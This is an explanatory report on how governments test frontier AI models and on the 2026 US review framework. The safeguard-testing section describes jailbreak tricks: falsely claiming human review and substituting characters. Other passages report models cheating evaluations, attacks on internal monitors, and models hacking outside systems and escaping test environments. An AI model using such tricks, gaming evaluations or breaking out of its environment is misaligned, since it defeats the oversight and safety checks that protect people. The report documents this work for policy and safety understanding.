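# Government safety evaluations of frontier AI models and how smaller developers can take part

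## Who tests frontier models for governments and how a test runs

In a government safety evaluation of a frontier AI model, a public body tests how much the model could help someone do serious harm and how well the developer's safeguards prevent this. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. The tests mainly cover security threats, specifically hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. Some take place before the developer releases the model, which evaluators call pre-deployment evaluation, and others take place after release.

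Governments have been testing frontier models for about three years. Most of the bodies that do this cannot require developers to provide a model, so they depend on voluntary participation. The US government has announced testing agreements with five very large companies. A university, nonprofit or young company that trains a capable model has no obvious place in that arrangement, although its model may raise the same safety questions.

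### Where the testing bodies came from

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. The British institute has run evaluations since that November, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Lutnick presented this as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security". The think tank IFP says the new mandate focuses more on national security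 risks and foreign developments.

In autumn 2026 the American centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Trump administration had just made "Super Intelligence" its official term for AI, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported on 30 September. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeat those the Commerce Department set out in June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is to be industry's main government contact for testing, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and assess foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors.

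The American centre does this on a small budget. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is consistent with the figure of £66 million a year that the legal think tank LawAI (2026) gives for UK AISI, which also has priority access to computing power. IFP puts the American centre's funding at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes a share of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan.

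The American centre's position is also unstable. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, after White House officials objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and as of 8 November the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this could soften findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. No statute establishes the centre. In June the House Science Committee worked on a bill to establish it, H.R. 9363, and voted to add the study of AI systems that carry out AI research to the centre's tasks.

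Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute, which started as a small "nucleus" drawing on two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. LawAI reports that a ministry spokesperson confirmed in early August that the nucleus was at work, though the institute's long-term legal form and the breadth of its remit were still undecided. The European Union has had an AI Office, part of the European Commission, since 2024. Many of these bodies belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared testing practice, according to UK AISI.

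### Who can demand a model and who has to ask

Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to open a general-purpose model to evaluation, under the EU AI Act. CAISI's mandate provides for "voluntary agreements", and UK AISI works through arrangements that are also voluntary, such as its recently expanded memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind.

Companies share unreleased models more readily with a scientific partner that has no enforcement powers than with an agency that might later fine them. In Germany, LawAI notes, the Federal Network Agency also enforces parts of the AI Act. It could in theory use information that a developer had shared with the new institute in confidence to ask the European Commission to open proceedings against that developer. LawAI therefore suggests that the institute pass only general findings to its two host agencies and withhold anything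 about a particular developer. The drawback of relying on consent is that a developer can refuse or delay.

The American agreements came in two rounds. The EA Crux Project's reference wiki, *US AI Safety Institute*, dates those with OpenAI and Anthropic to August 2024. UK AISI then announced joint US-British pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match its new directives. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. No newer total had appeared by early December 2026.

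SecureWorld overlooked Meta when it concluded in May that every major American laboratory now took part. On 24 June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only major US developer still holding out and that the administration was pushing it to submit. Hale (2026) quoted the company's reply in the headline *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. No signature seems to have been announced by early December.

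Developers can face considerable pressure to take part in voluntary testing, some of it commercial. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the May agreements amount to political insurance for corporate technology buyers, since a supplier out of favour in Washington is a risk to its customers. Taking part did not protect Anthropic, however. In March 2026, while CAISI was testing the company's models, the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons.

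These agreements are separate from the confidential review under Executive Order 14409, which concerns models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

### Agreement and access

Before an evaluation begins, the developer and the evaluators have to agree in writing on who may see the model, whose computers it runs on and what the evaluators may tell anyone else. They need these terms because an unreleased model is a trade secret and a list of ways to make it misbehave is dangerous. The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments and let experts from other parts of government join in. Those experts regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. Technical tools can also help protect confidential information. According to NIST, CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data and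 models without exposing them.

The form of access determines much of what evaluators can learn. In the simplest form, they use the ordinary service, sending the model requests over the internet and receiving the same answers as any customer. This shows how the product behaves in practice, but it can badly understate what the model can do, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, its score on a chemistry test doesn't measure its knowledge of chemistry. NIST said in its May statement that, for this reason, developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

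The deepest form of access is to the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Evaluators who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further and remove its refusals themselves. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service, guard the weights closely. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so a government can test one without asking permission.

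### Measuring what a model can do

Once they have access, the evaluators choose risk domains. CAISSI concentrates on the "demonstrable risks" in its mandate, and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI covers those and also studies loss of control (AI systems that act against the wishes of the people in charge of them) and how well chatbots persuade. Each domain needs its own specialists and tasks, so a body with $10 million a year cannot staff them all. IFP expects CAISSI to build its tests on weapons of mass destruction together with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have the expertise.

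A *capability test* measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Most begin with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program gives to the model and then scores. Chemistry tasks may be questions with known answers, while hacking tasks often require the model to find a hidden string of text in a practice computer system, so that success is easy to verify. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. It is meant to help agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). UK AISI began publishing dozens of evaluations as open-source software in November 2024, so outsiders can run those themselves.

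Benchmarks are easy to repeat and let evaluators compare models, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100. If those tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that kind, chance alone creates a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a rival that scores 66 may be no better. NIST's AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results, which would at least show such assumptions clearly. Common rules for the rest of the procedure are still new. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released a first draft, AI 800-2, for comment until 31 March 2026 and observed that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

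An evaluation result can also be wrong in ways that its margin of error doesn't capture. IFP points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it brute-forced a solution, or failed only because the question was faulty. Sometimes the model cheats, for instance by finding the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look. UK AISI reported cheating in its own evaluations in July 2026, and CAISSI has also discussed the problem on its research blog.

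*Elicitation* is the work evaluators do to get the best performance from a model, through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Much of this work now goes into the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model with a scaffold can act over many steps, such as running code or browsing the web, and is then called an *agent* or tool-using system. The scaffold can make a large difference. For example, a model that fails when it has one chance to write an attack program may succeed once it can run the program, read the error message and try again. IFP notes that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, so evaluators must experiment to find the setup that works best.

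Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the evaluators could not get it to succeed with their scaffold and budget. Someone with more patience might. The reliability of a report of low capability therefore depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's abilities.

Expert red-teaming fills some of the gaps that fixed tasks leave. Specialists such as virologists or professional penetration testers question the model freely, follow up on its answers, and judge whether its advice would work in a real laboratory or network. This helps them catch answers that sound plausible but would fail in practice. Government evaluators have an advantage over private ones because some of them know from classified work which steps of a weapons programme are hard. However, the results depend on which experts take part, and two teams may come away with different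 impressions of the same model.

To find out whether a model makes people more dangerous, evaluators try to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Benchmarks and expert judgments don't show this directly. The usual design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give both the same task, and compare the results when one group can use the model and the other can use only, say, a search engine. If 30 people in 100 succeed with the model and 20 in 100 without it (invented figures), the uplift is ten percentage points. Because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, the task has to be a harmless stand-in, and the value of the result depends heavily on how well it represents the real task. The result also depends on which tools the comparison group can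 use. If its members can use last year's models, the measured uplift shrinks even though the new model is just as capable.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so they are hard to fit into the weeks before a release. The rules for them are also the least settled part of the field in the United States. CAISSI published its first draft on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February 2027.

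### Testing whether the safeguards hold

In a *safeguard test*, evaluators try to get harmful help from a model with its protections in place, such as trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, and account checks. They need the version that customers will use. Capability tests use a copy stripped of these protections, so a full evaluation may require two forms of access to the same model.

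The techniques can be simple. In earlier work with the American centre, according to SecureWorld, testers got past Anthropic's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. Red-teamers most want to find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works across many kinds of forbidden request. UK AISI tracks how long its testers take to find one, which gives a rough measure of a safeguard's strength even though they have always succeeded so far. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described safeguards as improving, but added that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies.

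A team at UK AISI also attacks the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. It published its early lessons in July 2026.

A release decision needs test results on both capabilities and safeguards. Weak safeguards do little harm on a model that can't provide dangerous chemistry knowledge, but if a model is very capable, its safeguards may be the only thing preventing misuse. Safeguards are much harder to rely on when a model's weights are open because, as UK AISI notes, others can share and modify the model without oversight.

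### The report, and testing after release

The evaluators then tell the developer what they found. In the American and British systems, they have no formal power to block a release or order a repair. NIST describes the purpose of its agreements as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and the repairs at Anthropic are an example of such improvements. The government also learns about the model, which may be the larger benefit. According to IFP, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after it appeared in spring 2026.

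How much the public learns varies. UK AISI's trends report drew together two years of its testing. In the United States, Congress began to ask in August 2026 why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing research. NIST's news list does include the November draft on uplift and an assessment of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August. But there has been little public information about how the newest American models did in the government's tests.

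Testing continues after release, and the May 2026 agreements provide for it. A better scaffold can raise a model's abilities months after launch, and users find attacks that testers didn't think of. If a company has no agreement with a government, post-release testing may be the only kind the government can do. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the two governments' institutes, found that the model trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability. CAISI had evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. CAISI has also agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems that the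 government is considering buying.

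## The case for confidential, voluntary review of the most capable closed models

The Trump administration wants the government to examine only the few most capable closed models, confidentially and with their developers' agreement. Its main instrument is Executive Order 14409, signed by President Donald Trump on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Officials do not seem to have set out their whole argument in one place, but most of it is in the order and their later remarks.

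### Why review a few models in confidence

The argument for such review is that only a handful of models at any moment can find and exploit software flaws at the highest level, and a few large companies make them. One such model prompted the change of policy. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that security concerns about models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had led officials to reconsider safety measures they had earlier dismissed. If the danger is concentrated in a few models, the government can deal with most of it by examining those closely, and it can leave universities and start-ups with weaker models alone. The joint US-British assessment in July supports the premise, at least for that month, because it found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models in hacking.

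A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If hospitals, banks and power companies can use it before attackers do, they can repair their systems in time. Under the order's second section, the Treasury is to form a clearinghouse with industry that confirms flaws and coordinates the distribution of patches. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Review before release then becomes the first step in a process where the government sees a model first, followed by selected defenders and then the public.

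The administration also worries about losing time to China. The order names no rival country, but it refers to America's "global AI dominance" and attributes the American lead to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". While a review holds up an American model, Chinese developers can catch up and American defenders go without the better tool. A short review with a fixed maximum length limits that delay.

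Cooperation is also likely to be quicker than legislation. A company that agrees to a test can provide its model within days, while a bill may take years and may define dangerous models in terms that are soon out of date. When Axios published *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) on 9 September, Congress had not passed a law defining AI incidents or setting out how developers should report them. Administration officials, by contrast, designed a review process within their two-month deadline.

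There is also a case for keeping the tests secret. A public hacking test would show adversaries which abilities the government fears most, and perhaps which weaknesses in real systems it considers most serious. A developer could also train a model to score just below a published threshold. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepted that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. The government may also have an intelligence motive. In May an anonymous blog reposted a news article, *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), in which an unnamed official said early access was also meant to let intelligence agencies study and exploit new tools before Russia and China know of them. The sourcing is thin, but the claim fits a presidential memorandum of 5 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's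 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the test itself but much less to the procedural rules, because an adversary gains little from knowing which office a developer should contact.

### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

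Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. They are the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department acting through NIST. The order does not mention the government's main testing centre, then called CAISI.

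Clause (a) requires the departments to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to decide the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Department of War officials. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that excelled at chemistry but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

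Officials are to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Read strictly, the clause classifies only the benchmarking process, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) and Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too. A developer may therefore not know how close its model is to the threshold until an official chooses to tell it.

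The departments must design a voluntary framework with developers. Under clause (b)(i), a developer could use it to "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model still under development is covered. The developer decides whether to ask, and section 3 gives officials no power to examine a model without an invitation. The wording doesn't restrict this option to large companies, but the clause doesn't say which office answers. The NSA director sets the threshold, but someone still has to run the benchmark on each model and compare the result with the threshold.

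Under clause (b)(ii), a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), shortened this to 30 days before public release. But trusted partners are supposed to get the model before the public does. If they get it three weeks earlier, the government may first see it seven weeks before general release. The clause also sets no minimum, so a company that offered five days would still be taking part.

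Access is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders who might leak or steal a model. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of several frontier models would attract attackers. It adds that companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own red-teaming, and it doubts whether the review will always last long enough to find the risks.

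Under clause (b)(iii), developers and the government would jointly select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, although a place on the list could be worth a lot to a security company or a bank. In August it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

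Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing new models. The clause applies only to that section. Section 5 of the order preserves the powers that other laws give federal departments, and it states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The Commerce Department therefore keeps its power to control exports, and a company that thought the review had turned into licensing could not sue under clause (c). Section 3 does not specify what happens if reviewers find a covered model too dangerous to release.

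### The Anthropic controls and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5, meant for the general public, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Export-control law lets the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and it counts giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The directive therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) noted that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

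According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented.

The government allowed Mythos 5 to return partly some days before it fully lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. His statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Fortune (2026) quoted Lutnick as saying that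 officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. As concessions, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

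OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, came under government scrutiny before its general release. It was in limited preview in late June, and Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* on 29 June that it was waiting for government approval. It came out on 9 July after what Forlini described as close work between OpenAI and the government. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. So three leading developers had dealt with the government over new models before the framework in clause (b) was complete.

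### What is known of the August framework

The departments met their deadline. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. White House staff presented the framework to industry the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini. Attendees could not scan or photograph the final text, and Axios found that companies were therefore relying largely on memory.

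The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It exempts open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

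Axios reported that models under review are kept in secure storage, with limits on which employees may use them and detailed logs of everyone who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. The government asked companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release. This makes technical sense because further training can change a model and make earlier results obsolete, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

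The reported definition is hard to reconcile with the order. Under clause (a), a model is covered if it passes a measured threshold for hacking. The reported definition depends instead on whether a model is state of the art and on its national security risk in general, and it excludes open models, however capable they are at hacking. The classified benchmark may make the definition precise for those allowed to see it. But in September people close to the process told Axios that they still did not know how to define a covered model, and one of them summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean". They also did not know how to approach the government or who would review the models.

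This weakens the claim that cooperation is faster. The departments wrote a framework in 60 days, but more than a month later some of the intended companies could not tell how to use it. A large laboratory can resolve such doubts by calling officials it already deals with, an option that companies without those contacts lack. People familiar with the August meeting also expected the framework to leave out many developers of less advanced systems.

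The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there was still no sign of publication in early December. The order does not require publication. Before the August meeting, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the text.

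### The Accord, the task force and the December deadlines

A review that begins shortly before release comes too late for some dangers, because a model can already do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported several cases in which Claude models had got into outside systems without authorisation. The Claude models had reached the internet from test environments while Anthropic was still evaluating them. A pre-release review would have had to start much earlier to prevent these cases.

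The administration responded by asking the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains one page of commitments. The signatories overlap only partly with the companies that have testing agreements with the government. Microsoft has such an agreement but did not sign the Accord, while Meta signed although no one had announced a testing agreement with it.

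Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
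- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and sees that repairs happen.

Large companies already check their accounts in much the same way. The Accord is broader than the executive order in that it covers biological and chemical risks and applies during training. But none of its four layers involves a government evaluator. The company hires a private auditor, who will have little to measure against. Accountants work to detailed common standards, while NIST was still collecting comments on its first drafts for AI evaluation in 2026.

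Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but told reporters it was only "a start". The Accord creates no legal duty, though its text leaves open the possibility that the government may eventually want to turn the measures into law.

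A group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force now oversees the administration's side of this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. The group formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

On 3 December the force met the six companies and agreed the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House statement:

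| What each company has undertaken | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | End of 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Convene independent board members to check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

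These are modest steps. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the statement Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet every date in the table before anyone outside it had assessed any of its models.

The Accord could grow into an industry self-regulatory body like FINRA, a private organisation that, under government supervision, writes rules for American securities brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The AI companies have agreed only to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds, without giving a source, that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry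 group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. An industry body could update its rules faster than Congress can and would know the technology well. But smaller developers would have reason to worry if their largest competitors wrote those rules and gave them no vote.

### How voluntary the scheme is

The Accord is voluntary in that a company faces no legal penalty for breaking it. Whether the pre-release review is voluntary is harder to judge. Lee charged in June that the country had acquired a licensing system in practice, despite what the order promised. The sequence of events gives that charge some support. Anthropic lost its two most capable products overnight and got them back after accepting security commitments, and a competitor then waited for the government before releasing the next major model. Any company watching would have had a strong reason to cooperate,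 even though clause (c) left it free to refuse.

No official seems to have answered Lee's charge directly, but the administration has a reasonable legal reply. The export controls rested on a different law, and Lutnick tied their withdrawal to the risk of diversion. The controls and the talks over GPT-5.6 both fell outside the voluntary framework, because officials had not finished it. Anthropic's models were also back in 19 days, much sooner than a contested regulatory proceeding would normally allow, and Lutnick said the company no longer needed a licence.

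That reply shows that the order itself does not require a license, but it is weaker evidence that a leading company can safely decline a review. The controls stopped both Americans and foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic's concessions look much like the conditions a licensing agency would attach to a permit. A formal licensing system might suit companies better in some ways, since it would have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the order alongside the action against Anthropic, including how that action affects companies' compliance. The best evidence that companies have a real choice would be a leading developer that declined a review, released its model and suffered no consequences, but none of the cases reported over the summer fits that description.

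Smaller developers are under little pressure to join a framework that will probably leave most of them out, but export-control law can still apply to them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality. Anthropic could not establish this at short notice, and a company with 20 employees could probably not do so either. Such a company could face the same export controls without having had a chance to discuss its model with the reviewers.

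## The case for published rules that every developer can read

Many critics of the administration's review agree that the government should test the most capable models, but they object that officials have shown the rules to only a few companies. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September 2026 to ask for the text of the framework that officials had finished in August. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington policy nonprofit, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the letter. The signatories often disagree about regulation. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour small government, signed alongside Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Center for American Progress.

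ARI and its partners asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. They pointed out that the review gives the government power to restrict the public's access to an important technology, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it works on its own rules. They also warned that a framework "shared only with the largest AI companies" puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

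News reports support their account of who saw the text. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Some smaller companies did attend the White House meeting on 4 August. But in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

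### A line that developers cannot see

A 40-person company might be training a model to find software flaws. If the government will treat that model as a covered frontier model, the company should plan for up to 30 days of government access, agree on how officials will protect its secrets, and give its customers a later release date. It has to make these decisions months before the model is finished. Axios reported in August that companies wanted clarity early for this reason.

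Governments usually give businesses more notice than developers get under the June order. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, compares the order's review with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can examine later. Hickok adds that even a participating company's developers may not learn how their model scored if they lack security clearance.

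Publishing the framework would only partly solve this problem. The threshold would stay classified, and the framework's main terms are reportedly vague. A small developer who read it might learn whom to contact and how the government would handle a model, but not how close the model was to the threshold. Most small developers are so far below the threshold that its exact position doesn't matter to them. Companies near the frontier that lack contacts in Washington have the most to lose from secrecy, along with makers of specialised models that are unusually good at hacking. Since the order lets developers ask whether their models are covered, a public contact address and a deadline for the answer would help these companies more than knowing the exact threshold.

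Secrecy also makes it harder for the government to recruit participants. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described an industry worry that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Developers need to understand what they are volunteering for, so this objection should trouble even officials who care only about security. According to the same report, officials told companies they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework, but they did not intend to publish it.

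### The advantage of having read the rules

A company that knows the rules can schedule its releases around them, and one that commented on the draft, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did, may have shaped them to suit itself. In *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, Stan (2026) described this as an advantage for incumbents, the companies that already lead the market. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators asked administration officials in October about industry influence on the framework.

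Smaller laboratories also fear losing customers. Some told Nolan that the review could push buyers towards closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, so they might be unable to earn the same approval.

However, a developer that takes part in the review may have to delay a release. Nolan thinks the reported limits on access might even stop a company's own staff from freely using their model during the review. Developers outside the framework can release whenever they like, and some observers told Nolan that this could help companies trying to catch up. Exclusion could therefore help or hurt a developer, depending on whether customers treat the review as a mark of quality. Nobody seems to have published evidence on that yet. The smaller laboratories' fear would seem much more justified if banks and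 hospitals began to require a government review in their purchasing contracts.

Early access gives the order's "trusted partners" a clearer advantage. A security company that gets a model several weeks early can find flaws and sell fixes before its competitors have the same tool. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, argues that a partner's competitors do not know what the partner has learned, and that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become partners.

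A government document from that lawsuit suggests how partners are chosen. It describes messages in which officials told AI laboratories which partners they had cleared, and it says the names came from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. If that is the usual route, a hospital or security start-up that doesn't already buy from a leading laboratory has little chance of early access. Publishing the framework would not change this unless it included criteria for choosing partners and a way to apply.

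### Discretion and favouritism

Adam Conner, the vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries most about what officials could do with unwritten powers. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues, as Lee does, that the country now has a licensing system in practice. Conner thinks OpenAI had noticed what the export controls did to Anthropic when it agreed two weeks later to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news", and OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the administration approved it. Adam Thierer, a free-market advocate at the R Street Institute, also told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

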